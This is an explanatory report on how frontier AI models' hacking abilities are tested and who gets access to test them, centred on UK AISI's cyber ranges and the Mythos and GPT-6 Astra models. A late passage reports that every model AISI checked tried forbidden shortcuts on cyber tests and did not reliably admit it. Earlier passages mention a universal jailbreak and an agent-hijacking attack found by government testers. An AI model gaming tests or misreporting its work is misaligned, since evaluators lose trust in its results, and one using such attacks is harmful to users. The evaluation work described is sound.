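# Independent evaluation of frontier AI models' cyber capabilities: access, expertise and funding

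## How is a model's hacking ability tested, and who does the testing?

A cyber capability evaluation tests how well an AI model can find weaknesses in computer systems and break into them. These tests matter most for frontier models, which are general-purpose models among the most capable of their time, such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. Developers, the companies that train these models and control who may use them, run their own tests, as do governments, research groups and security firms. The results can influence official security advice. After two OpenAI models broke into a hardened test network in late 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) urged organisations to revisit their risk assessments, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

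How reliable are outside findings about a model's hacking ability when the developer usually decides who may test it, for how long and with what information? How could a society organise and pay for testers whom neither developers nor politicians control?

### Finding a flaw and using it

A vulnerability is a weakness in software, and an exploit is a working way to use it. A zero-day is a vulnerability that the software's maker does not yet know about. Finding a vulnerability and exploiting it are separate skills, because a flaw alone is not enough for an attack. *FrontierCyber*, the security firm Irregular's account of its own test suite, explains that the faulty code may not run in the set-up people actually use, an attacker's input may never reach it, or the flaw may not combine with others into a route to anything valuable.

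Tests can also measure how well a system repairs flaws. In a contest that the US defence research agency DARPA concluded in August 2025, the finalists' systems found 54 of 70 planted flaws and patched 43 of those, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Cyber Challenge Winners Revealed in DARPA's $4M Cybersecurity Showdown*. A model can be much better at some skills than at others. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 100% on short exercises in vulnerability research and exploitation, compared with 85% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. On evasion, or avoiding detection, GPT-6 Astra scored 52% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 51%.

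### The kinds of test

The simplest tests are sets of questions about security. A program can mark multiple-choice answers directly. A second language model marks open-ended answers using a guide that experts wrote, and the evaluators check its marks against human ones. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes this method and was published by the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the British government body that tests frontier models. Question sets are cheap and easy to repeat, but they measure what a model knows about hacking rather than whether it can hack.

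In a capture-the-flag task, or CTF, the model must break into a deliberately weak system and retrieve a hidden string, the flag, so scoring can be automatic. UK AISI grades its tasks by the experience a human would need, from apprentice level (under a year) to expert level (typically ten years or more). One weakness of CTFs is that they mostly test one skill at a time. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body of the large developers, adds two others. Published solutions may be in a model's training data, and developers give their models different tools for these tasks, which makes scores hard to compare across companies.

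Benchmarks of known vulnerabilities test whether a model can reproduce or exploit publicly known flaws in real software. Developers cite several of these in their own reports, including CyberGym (Anthropic) and CVE-Bench (OpenAI). Because the flaws' causes and patches are often public, a model may succeed partly through recall rather than skill. The best models are also nearing the maximum score on tests with fixed tasks. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, it reported a score of 100% on ExploitBench. This is called saturation, when the strongest models score so high that a test no longer tells them apart.

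A cyber range is a simulated computer network in which the model must carry out an attack of many steps. UK AISI's range The Last Ones imitates a small company's network and has 32 steps, from initial reconnaissance to full takeover, which the institute estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports the first complete solution, but also notes that nobody defends the network and that a model isn't penalized for setting off alarms. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* calls for active defenders in such tests to address limits like these. Most of UK AISI's ranges stay private, but *AgentCyberRange* (2026), from the Nuwa Frontier AI Safety Lab, offers an open one that other researchers can run.

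Tests on real systems come closest to an actual attack. Irregular's FrontierCyber suite tests models on physical phones, routers, databases and widely used software with their normal defences in place. Irregular doesn't plant flaws or tell the model where to look. To keep the test repeatable, it fixes the target, the goal and the starting position, and hides a flag that appears only if the model reaches the goal. In one challenge, the only way to attack a phone was to send it a text message, and a model tried to use the message to trigger the phone's voice assistant.

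This realism makes scoring harder. Without a planted flaw, nobody knows in advance how difficult a challenge is, so Irregular estimates the difficulty and corrects the estimate after seeing how models perform. The targets also change as their makers patch them, so a June run of one model can't be compared with a September run of another, even on the same version of the suite.

Two other methods involve people directly. In expert red-teaming, security professionals probe the model by hand. In an uplift study, researchers compare how well people do a task with and without the model. Both take far more human time than an automated test, and evaluators use them more sparingly.

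### One test from start to finish

UK AISI spent five months building its Zero Energy range with the US security firm SpecterOps. The range simulates the network of a fictional research company, with separate Windows domains for its offices, administrators and researchers. The NCSC reviewed the design and found no complete route to the target, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*. UK AISI had not expected any public model to finish the range in 2026.

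The evaluators first need a checkpoint, a saved version of the model from one point in its development. For GPT-6.2 Astra, they tested a pre-release version from 10 to 13 November. Two checkpoints of the same model can differ greatly. UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a later checkpoint of Mythos Preview completed a cyber range that the earlier one had not. Zero Energy also called for safeguards-off versions, which lack the refusals and filters that public users encounter.

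The scaffold is the software that connects a model to its tools. The model writes a command, the scaffold runs it and returns the output, and the model uses that output to write the next command. In Zero Energy, the model worked from a machine running Kali Linux, an operating system that comes with hacking tools. The machine was connected to the simulated network but not the internet, and the model had no login credentials. Its only instruction was to obtain the password hash (the scrambled form in which Windows stores a password) of the research domain's chief administrator account.

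Evaluators normally limit each run to a budget of tokens, which are fragments of words. The run ends once the model has read and written that many. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy used 73.1 million tokens, took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

A model does not act the same way every time, so a single attempt proves little. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, and that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in the 11 it completed, while an infrastructure fault cut off one more. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Scoring this test was simple because the model either had the hash or did not. On The Last Ones, UK AISI also counts how many of the 32 steps a model completes, which distinguishes a model that nearly finished from one that never got started.

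A test's result depends on the set-up as much as on the model. In the test reported in UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), a misconfigured router let the models reach internal systems that the designers had meant to shield. No security team watched the network, a Windows feature that protects stored credentials was off, and the patches dated from before September. The paper concludes that the models can compromise "a more secure network without human help", which is fair if "more secure" means more secure than The Last Ones. Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra on other targets and found that it could not successfully attack fully hardened ones. Both findings can be true, because evaluators have no common standard for how much protection makes a target "hardened".

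### Why a strong model can look weak

Evaluators use the word elicitation for the work of getting a model to show its full ability, through prompts, tools, time and computing budget. Poor elicitation nearly always errs in one direction, towards a score that is too low. (The exception is an evaluator who tunes the prompts on the very tasks that later count. UK AISI keeps separate tasks for the two purposes.)

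Refusals can make a model look less capable than it is. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to trick its models into giving forbidden cyber assistance, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. A tester who counted each refusal as a failure could rank Astra, the newer model, below Sol. With the safeguards off, Zero Energy ranked Astra higher.

Testing with a small token budget can also understate a model's ability, and this is harder to notice. UK AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a joint study with Irregular, found that each doubling of the token budget adds roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. In the study's illustration, a model succeeds 5% of the time at 2 million tokens and 30% at 50 million, a gain of about five points per doubling. Models solved around 8% of the institute's tasks only when the budget rose from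 10 million to 50 million tokens.

A token cap lowers scores most on the longest tasks, because models run out of tokens on those first. UK AISI's *More compute, more capability* measures this with a time horizon, the length of task, in hours of a human expert's work, that a model completes 80% of the time. One recent model's horizon rose from about 40 minutes at 2.5 million tokens to about 4 hours at 50 million. No model finished The Last Ones with less than 30 million. A failure at a low cap may therefore mean only that the evaluator stopped the model too soon, so a score is close to meaningless unless the token budget is reported with it.

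UK AISI caps models at 2.5 million tokens for its long-running trend line. The low cap keeps test conditions the same from year to year. Without it, the newest models succeed so often that the institute cannot calculate a time horizon for them.

### Who runs the tests

Developers' own teams do the most testing and see the most, but they judge the results against thresholds that their employers wrote. OpenAI's highest threshold, "Critical", applies to a model that can find and build working zero-day exploits in many hardened real-world systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a high-level goal. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI said it could not rule out that the model met this threshold. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* summarises a keynote in which Rumman Chowdhury of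 the non-profit Humane Intelligence raised a long-standing objection to relying on such judgments alone, which is that companies write their own tests and then grade themselves.

UK AISI is the most prominent publisher of cyber results among government bodies. Its American counterpart is the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It was called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025, and the department had renamed it again, to CAISSI, by October 2026. The US National Security Agency, a signals-intelligence service, has knowledge of real attacks that few civilian testers can match. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science links government evaluators from nine countries and the European Union, according to its *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026).

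The non-profits include METR, which estimates the length of the software tasks that AI models can complete, and Epoch AI, whose MirrorCode test has models rebuild existing programs from scratch. Both measure programming, which is close to hacking but broader. Among private companies, Irregular specialises in offensive cyber tests, while Vals AI and EquiStamp are smaller and evaluate models more generally. University groups mostly build tests that others run. Stanford researchers created Cybench, a set of CTF tasks that Amazon, Anthropic and Meta have all cited, and a Berkeley group created CyberGym.

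### What "independent" can mean

A third-party evaluation is a test by an organisation separate from the model's developer. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) defines it in much the same way. This definition covers only independence of ownership.

Financial independence is harder to achieve than organizational independence. An evaluator with its own board and premises may still depend on fees from the companies whose models it tests. Philanthropy has provided some of the needed funding, but an article in Tech Policy Press calls it unpredictable and insufficient, and proposes that developers pay into a common fund. Some research on the problem also relies on industry support, including Hurel and colleagues' paper, which came from a project supported by Google. The paper states that its views are not necessarily Google's.

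Independence of method means that the evaluator chooses the tasks, tools, budget and scoring. An outsider who reruns a developer's benchmark with the developer's settings can catch calculation errors but will repeat any mistakes in the test's design. The Frontier Model Forum itself lists independent methods among the benefits of outside assessment.

An evaluator with the right to publish can release findings that the developer dislikes, but does not have to release everything. Canada's AI safety institute, in a piece that UK AISI summarises, recommends being open about an evaluation's purpose and method while withholding cyber datasets that could help an attacker. The evaluator has the right to publish only if it, rather than the developer, decides what to withhold.

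An evaluator can have some of these four without the others, and none of them gives it access to a model to test. UK AISI is part of the British government and designed Zero Energy with partners it chose, but it could run GPT-6.2 Astra before release and without safeguards only because OpenAI allowed it to.

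## Why have governments depended on AI companies for access and explanation?

UK AISI needed OpenAI's permission because OpenAI, like Anthropic, keeps the weights of its best models to itself. Weights are the numbers a model learns during training, and anyone with a copy of them can run the model on their own computers. Without the weights, customers send text to a server run by the company or a cloud partner, and the server returns the model's reply. Outside testers normally use the same kind of connection, so the company chooses which version they reach and can switch that version off.

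Open-weight models do not create this dependence, because anyone can download their weights. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* mentions that CAISI has published an evaluation of China's DeepSeek. CAISI did not have to ask DeepSeek for its weights, because the company publishes them.

Lawmakers could require developers to give government testers access, but Britain and the United States have relied on voluntary agreements with companies. The EU's AI Act goes further, although the European Commission could not use the relevant powers until 2 August 2026, and the main duties begin only when a company puts a model on the European market. According to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus*, Laura Caroli, who helped draft the act, told Politico that the EU had been sidelined over Anthropic's Mythos Preview because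 the company had not released it.

The companies also know things about their models that outsiders cannot learn from the replies alone. Between May and August 2025, UK AISI tested the safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent. OpenAI supplied unpublished prototypes of its safeguard systems, internal policy guidance and access to its own safety-monitoring models, according to CyberScoop's *Top AI companies have spent months working with US, UK governments*. Without such material, a tester whose request is refused may not know whether the model declined it or a separate filter blocked it.

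Governments also have fewer specialists and less computing power than the companies. Jessica Ji of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told CNN that CAISI lacks the staff and computing resources of the big technology firms (Gold, *Microsoft, Google and xAI will let the government test their AI models*). UK AISI has more than 100 technical staff and can pay above standard rates. The Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, had more than 125 staff but was still struggling to fill leadership posts in autumn 2025. Its pay scales were rigid, and its hiring took so many months that candidates accepted other jobs. A shortage of specialists can also limit a government's access to models. The Decoder credits UK AISI's early access partly to the researchers it had recruited from OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

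### Voluntary agreements from 2023 to 2026

Britain set up its testing body in 2023 as the Frontier AI Taskforce, but access to models before release came slowly. By The Decoder's count in April 2026, it had tested at least 16 models, only three of which were unreleased frontier models. Testing after release can still help defenders, but attackers may also have the model by then.

The United States reached its first agreements in August 2024, when CAISI was still called the U.S. AI Safety Institute. OpenAI and Anthropic each signed a memorandum that promised access to major new models before and after their public release, according to *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, published by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency that houses CAISI. The Americans also planned to work with UK AISI on suggesting safety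 improvements to the two companies. Jackson (2024) points out in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* that the memoranda are not legally binding, so the government could not sue a company for withholding a model.

In November 2024, UK AISI announced that it and its American counterpart had jointly evaluated an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release. The cooperation continued after the change of US administration, and in autumn 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic both described their work with the two institutes. Whittaker again calls this work voluntary in *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security*.

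In May 2026, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI also signed agreements with CAISI. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. The agreements allow testing in classified settings, and experts from other parts of the government can take part. NIST says developers "frequently" supply models with reduced or removed safeguards, which implies that they do not always do so. It announced no penalty for a company that declines.

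Microsoft agreed to build shared datasets and testing procedures with US government scientists and signed a similar agreement with UK AISI, according to Insurance Journal. OpenAI and Anthropic also renegotiated their 2024 memoranda to fit the Trump administration's priorities. CAISI then had agreements with five of the leading American developers. The agreements came a month after Anthropic announced a model that many governments wanted to test, though few were able to.

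### Who could test Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but decided not to release it publicly. Instead, it supplied the model through Project Glasswing to organisations that would use it to find and repair flaws in important software. Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* names twelve launch partners, including Anthropic itself, Apple, Google, Microsoft, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software received access. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in credits for using the model and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups.

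Anthropic's stated reason was that attackers could use the same abilities as defenders. In a statement quoted by Fortune (2026), it said it expected such abilities to spread soon, "potentially beyond actors who are committed to deploying them safely". Project Glasswing would give defenders a head start. In June, the company added in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that a general release would need much stronger safeguards against misuse, which neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had built yet.

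Some observers also suspected a commercial motive. When an interviewer asked Thorsten Holz, scientific director of the Max Planck Institute for Security and Privacy, whether the warning was a publicity stunt or a real danger, he replied, "Probably both." The interview, Max Planck Society's *Claude Mythos, ChatGPT-5.5 and cybersecurity* (2026), also mentions that Anthropic planned to sell shares to the public that year. Outsiders needed results from a source other than Anthropic to judge how much of the warning to believe.

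Project Glasswing could supply only some of the information needed to judge Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities. A bank that scans its own code with the model learns which flaws it finds there, but not how it would perform as an attacker on an unfamiliar network or how it compares with other models on the same tasks. Glasswing's members joined to defend their systems, and when Anthropic enlarged the programme in June, it listed safety testers among the groups it hoped to add later.

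UK AISI had the access it needed to run a controlled test, and it published its results within a week of the announcement. Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, wrote that the government had already "taken action based on our findings", according to Gizmodo's *European Cyber Agencies Feel Left Out of Anthropic’s Spooky AI Party*.

Access within the US government was uneven. Axios reported on 21 April that the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect American banks, power plants and other essential services, could not use Mythos Preview, though Anthropic had briefed the agency on what the model could do. CAISI was reportedly testing the model. The National Security Agency was using it, even though the Defense Department, which oversees the NSA, had declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk. The Treasury was still negotiating for access, and the national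 cyber director was among the officials seeking it for more civilian agencies.

Axios could not determine why CISA had been slower than the others. The agency had lost more than a third of its workforce, and its acting director had told Congress that its resources were more limited than he would like.

Most European agencies had less than CISA. Politico contacted eight national cybersecurity agencies in Europe, and only Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) confirmed that it was in talks with Anthropic about the model, which it had not been able to test. ENISA, the EU's own cybersecurity agency, declined to say whether it was in contact with the company. Gizmodo understood from Politico's survey that some of the eight had seen a limited preview of an unknown kind, while The Decoder's account of the survey describes almost no visibility.

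The Decoder blames Europe's exclusion mainly on its lack of a testing body with UK AISI's technical skill, and notes that Anthropic had signed the EU's voluntary code of practice. The lack of such a body is plausibly part of the explanation, but Anthropic also chose whom to admit, and expertise did not always determine who got access. Researchers from a Max Planck institute in Germany worked with Anthropic on a study of Mythos Preview that spring, and in April the BSI was still waiting for access.

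### Europe's negotiations, and Washington's part in them

OpenAI offered the European Commission access to one of its new models in May. George Osborne, a former British finance minister who led the talks for OpenAI, wrote to the Commission that the company had also begun to contact member states, according to LaCasse in *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*. LaCasse presents the offer as OpenAI's attempt to position itself as an alternative to Anthropic. Osborne said the access was meant to help European institutions, utilities and other infrastructure defend themselves, which, as with Glasswing, is a narrower aim than evaluation.

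Anthropic had declined to attend a European Parliament hearing, citing short notice, and its talks with the AI Office had not given the office access to its Mythos model. By 28 May the Commission had received "extensive information" about Mythos's risks, and its officials were due in San Francisco to ask for access to the model, according to the Miami Herald's *EU braces for talks with Anthropic on access to Mythos AI model*.

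A European agency seeking access to Mythos might have to persuade the US government as well as Anthropic. One person familiar with the talks said that EU access would probably require US government approval. White House officials had recently cited security concerns in rejecting Anthropic's plan to supply the model to several dozen more companies and organisations.

On 1 June, Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported that Anthropic would admit ENISA to Project Glasswing. The next day Anthropic announced that it was extending the programme to about 150 new organisations in more than 15 countries. But an ENISA source said that the agency's access "has not yet been confirmed", and the two sides still had to agree on how to keep the model secure, according to Pisonero Hernández's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model*. Heise's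 *Anthropic opens Mythos* reports that they were also negotiating how much access Anthropic would have to EU systems when European bodies used Mythos. An agency that sends its code to a company's model may have to reveal its own weaknesses to that company.

On 12 June the US government intervened again, ordering Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from two newer models, Mythos 5 and its more restricted version, Fable 5. To comply, Anthropic disabled both models for every customer, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). National Technology News' *Anthropic leaves select firms with Mythos access* reports that some Glasswing members kept access to the older Mythos Preview. The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on 30 June. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos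 sends mixed signals* (2026) called the administration's approach volatile.

ENISA began testing Mythos 5 in September, five months after Anthropic had announced the first Mythos model, but it got access to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra within about a week of its release, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*. The Commission has not said whether its new legal powers led Anthropic to grant access sooner. ENISA is allowed to use Mythos 5 only for defence and did not receive the newer Mythos 5.1, according to Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay*.

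Britain's better position was fragile too. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without first giving it to UK AISI. The Financial Times reported that this had never happened with a major model before (The Next Web, *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*). Comparable American organisations did receive it before release. Later that month, the White House reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold their next models from the British until US authorities had tested them (ITPro, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*). A senior US official told Politico that this was the policy for every new frontier model.

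On 12 October, Narayan announced that UK AISI was evaluating the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* (Stan, 2026) reports his assurance that early access would continue. In November, the institute tested GPT-6.2 Astra before its release. However, Narayan did not promise that the arrangement would last. *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* (The Indian Express) quotes him as saying that a country that relies on another's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

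### Why a briefing cannot replace a test

A government depends on an AI company for access when it cannot run a model without the company's consent. It depends on the company for explanation when it needs the company's staff to tell it how the model works, which version the government has, or what the company's own tests found. The table shows where the main public bodies stood on access and explanation during the first months of Mythos Preview.

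| Body | Access to Mythos Preview, April to June 2026 | Explanation from Anthropic | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | Tested it and published results in April | Extent not public | AISI |
| CAISI (US) | Reportedly testing it in April | Briefing for its parent department | Axios |
| National Security Agency (US) | Using it in April | Extent not public | Axios |
| CISA (US) | None as of 21 April | Briefing | Axios |
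| BSI (Germany) | None as of mid-April | Conversations with the developers | The Decoder |
| European Commission | None as of 28 May | "Extensive information" on risks | Miami Herald |
| ENISA (EU) | Offered around 1 June, terms unsettled | Talks about the terms of access | Pisonero Hernández |

Claudia Plattner, the president of Germany's BSI, said her agency had not yet been able to test Anthropic's Mythos Preview but had gained insight into how it works from personal discussions with the developers, according to *Germany’s cyber agency alarmed by AI tool from the US* (2026). Anthropic had announced that the model had found thousands of serious weaknesses, including some in every widely used operating system and web browser. Plattner took the announcement very seriously and expected "upheavals" in how organisations deal with vulnerabilities.

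Suppose that Anthropic's engineers had shown the BSI a complete record of one successful attack. The BSI's specialists could have judged whether each step made sense and, with enough detail, reproduced the flaw to confirm that it was real. But they would not have learned how many other attempts had failed, how much human help the model had needed, or whether it would do as well on a target that Anthropic had not picked. Because the company selects the facts in a briefing, the briefing can give a wrong overall impression even if every fact is true.

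UK AISI could answer some of these questions because it chose the targets and counted the attempts. On The Last Ones, its simulated company network, Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 of the 32 steps. The model did not finish Cooling Tower, a second range focused on industrial control technology, and the testers could see that it had got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part. Without that detail, a power company might have concluded that its control systems were safe from the model. The BSI could have learned about such a failure only if somebody chose to mention it.

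According to Gizmodo, a spokesperson for the Dutch cybersecurity agency described the same difficulty to Politico, saying that the real impact of the vulnerabilities was "difficult to verify without technical details". More detail would have helped the agency check the individual flaws, but it would still have had to run the model to check its general ability.

An official can pass on a company's account without making clear where it came from. On 6 May, Lucilla Sioli, the AI Office's director, told members of the European Parliament that "in our analysis of the model" her office had seen significant capabilities. According to LaCasse, she also confirmed that the office did not have access to Mythos. The analysis must therefore have drawn on other people's evidence, such as Anthropic's documents or UK AISI's published results. It may well have been right, but anyone who treated it as independent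 confirmation would have counted the same evidence twice.

In June, Anthropic had a similar problem with a claim by the US government. The government's order gave no specific details of its security concern, and the company said that officials had offered only verbal evidence that someone could bypass Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic then examined a report that it believed lay behind the order, and concluded that other public models could find the same simple flaws. It could make that comparison because it had the models, whereas the BSI did not have Mythos Preview when faced with a claim about it.

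Access without explanation also has weaknesses. The Next Web pointed out that when ENISA began its tests in September, neither the Commission nor Anthropic said publicly which configuration of Mythos 5 ENISA had received. Anthropic had separately released Mythos 5.1 with different safeguards, so readers of ENISA's results will need to know which safeguards were in place.

Even when outside researchers design a study, it can be unclear who did what. The Max Planck Society says its researchers tested Mythos Preview in collaboration with Anthropic, but also that they commissioned tests from the company. In the first case, the researchers may have operated the model themselves. In the second, they would have relied on Anthropic to run the tasks they designed and report the results.

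### What officials gained from working with company staff

Governments would also lose information if they tested models without the companies' involvement. In their 2025 projects, OpenAI and Anthropic gave government researchers access to models, training data and classifiers (separate programs that detect dangerous requests), according to CyberScoop. OpenAI also supplied test versions with no guardrails. These let officials study each layer of protection separately, which ordinary customers cannot do.

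One result of the work with CAISI was the discovery of two new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's agents, models that can operate a computer or browser for a user. OpenAI's engineers at first thought these were useless to an attacker because of other defences. Researchers then combined them with a known method of hijacking an agent by corrupting the information it uses to decide what to do. The combined attack took over another user's agent about half the time. An attacker could then have controlled the computer systems the agent could reach and impersonated the user on websites where that user had logged in.

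In Anthropic's work with the two governments, testers found a universal jailbreak, a method that gets around a model's safeguards across many kinds of request. It also evaded the standard detection tools. Anthropic rebuilt its whole safeguard system instead of fixing only that flaw. The company concluded that deeper access helps government testers find more sophisticated flaws, and said that officials' knowledge of intelligence analysis and real threats complements its own engineering. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* predicts that outside evaluators will need still more access as models grow more sophisticated.

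These successes come mostly from the companies' own accounts, and they concern safeguards, where companies and governments want much the same thing. A developer benefits when a government tester finds a hole in its defences before a criminal does. It has less reason to welcome a finding that its model is better at hacking than the company had claimed, because that could delay a release or bring new restrictions. Cooperation on jailbreaks is therefore weak evidence that a company would be as open about a model's hacking ability if the findings threatened its plans.

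## What did outside testers establish about Anthropic's Mythos model, and what did they take on trust?

Anthropic said it was withholding Mythos Preview because of how well the model could hack, so it had no incentive to play that ability down, and outsiders worried that it was exaggerating. UK AISI could run its own tests and publish the results. Most other outsiders had to rely on scores someone else had produced, a scan someone else had run, or Anthropic's description of what the model had done.

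### Anthropic's claims

Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) set out Anthropic's technical case in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, published the day the company announced the model. They report that Mythos Preview has found thousands of serious flaws and can exploit zero-days in every major operating system and web browser when a user tells it to. The oldest flaw they had found was a 27-year-old one in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Some Anthropic engineers with no security training asked the model for an exploit overnight and had a working one by morning.

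The clearest comparison with an older model uses Mozilla's Firefox browser. Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's previous best, had turned flaws in the browser's JavaScript engine into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview did it 181 times. According to the model's system card, the safety document Anthropic publishes with a major new model, there were 250 trials, each starting from crashes that Opus 4.6 had already found. The engine ran without the browser's sandbox, which keeps a hijacked page away from the rest of the computer. Almost every success relied on the same two bugs. The 181 exploits are therefore good evidence that the model can reliably build exploits from promising bugs, but weak evidence of how many different flaws it can exploit. Mythos Preview also beat the older models in a version of the test without those two bugs.

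Outsiders could not check most of the zero-days because more than 99% were still unpatched, and publishing the details would have helped attackers. Carlini and colleagues admit that this makes some of their claims hard to verify, and they offer two substitutes. One is a set of cryptographic hashes, which are short fingerprints of documents. If Anthropic later publishes a document that matches one of the hashes, readers will know that the company already had it in April. A match would not show whether the model found the flaw without help, or how many earlier searches had failed.

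The other substitute is a review by security contractors hired by Anthropic. They read 198 of the model's reports and gave the same severity rating as the model in 89% of them, and a rating within one level in 98%. If that rate holds for the remaining reports, Carlini and colleagues write, they include over a thousand more critical vulnerabilities. But Anthropic sends the model's highest-severity findings to human reviewers, so the 198 were probably not a random sample, and the rate could be lower among the rest.

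In June Anthropic also claimed that Mythos could turn newly disclosed flaws into working exploits in hours instead of weeks, according to Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026). Anthropic's own team tested this on flaws in Firefox and the Windows kernel that became public in January and February. The team chose flaws disclosed after the models' training data ended, so that the models could not have memorised the answers.

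### UK AISI's tests

UK AISI found that Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level capture-the-flag tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. The figure is an average over five runs of up to 50 million tokens each. It is evidence of strong skills when each is tested separately.

In The Last Ones, the 32-step company network, a model must steal sensitive data from a protected internal database. According to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), this requires combining reconnaissance, credential theft, reverse engineering and movement from one machine to another. AISI gave Mythos Preview ten attempts of up to 100 million tokens each. It completed all 32 steps in three of them, becoming the first model to do so, and averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6, the next-best model. Mythos Preview was still making progress as it approached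 the token limit, so AISI expects it would have scored higher with more tokens.

Anthropic later supplied a newer checkpoint, which finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts in UK AISI's tests. It was also the first model to finish Cooling Tower, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes Cooling Tower as a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts, as did the first Mythos checkpoint.

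AISI's suite of shorter tasks showed little difference between the two companies' models. Only six of its tasks take an expert eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, even with 2.5 million tokens per task, and GPT-5.5 solved five every time.

The ranges had no defenders, no defensive software and no penalty for setting off alarms, and they gave the model network access at the start, which a real attacker would first have to gain. AISI therefore limited its conclusion to small, weakly defended company systems and wrote that it could not say for sure whether Mythos Preview could attack well-defended ones. It planned ranges with stronger defences, and its later Zero Energy range partly met that aim.

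A success can also overstate a model's ability if the model took a forbidden shortcut. UK AISI has since begun to monitor its cyber tests for such shortcuts, and every model it checked tried to cheat. Mythos Preview tried in 7.8% of runs, the lowest rate of five models, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. The models did not reliably report the behaviour when asked, so a tester has to examine the record of each run, which AISI had because it ran the tests itself.

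### What ten attempts can show

Each of AISI's range results comes from only ten attempts, so luck could have moved the counts a good deal. A 95% Wilson interval is a standard way to express this uncertainty: it gives the range of true success rates that fit the observed count reasonably well. If a share p of n attempts succeeded, and z is 1.96 (the value for 95% confidence), the two ends of the interval are

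(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

For 3 successes in 10, the formula gives an interval centered on 0.36 that extends 0.25 in each direction, or about 11% to 60%. For 6 in 10, it gives about 31% to 83%.

Any true rate between 31% and 60% is compatible with both counts, but this doesn't prove that the two rates are equal. If the checkpoints were equally good, their nine successes in 20 attempts would split at least as unevenly as 6 to 3 about 37% of the time by chance (Fisher's exact test). If the true rates were 30% and 60%, AISI would need roughly 42 attempts with each checkpoint to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

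Only the newer checkpoint finished Cooling Tower, which also suggests that it was better. But even if the earlier one had made ten attempts and failed them all, chance alone would produce a split that uneven about 21% of the time. Together, the results from the two ranges make it likely that the newer checkpoint was better, but they give little indication of how much better.

A single complete run in ten attempts, if the model did not cheat, proves that it can finish the range without human help. A score of 0 from 10 is not enough to establish that a range is too hard for a model, because one that succeeds in 10% of attempts on average would still fail all ten about 35% of the time.

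All ten attempts took place on one simulated network, The Last Ones, so the interval of 11% to 60% describes the model's success rate only on that network. More attempts there would not show how often the model would break into other companies' networks. To estimate that, AISI would need many different simulated networks, and it had two.

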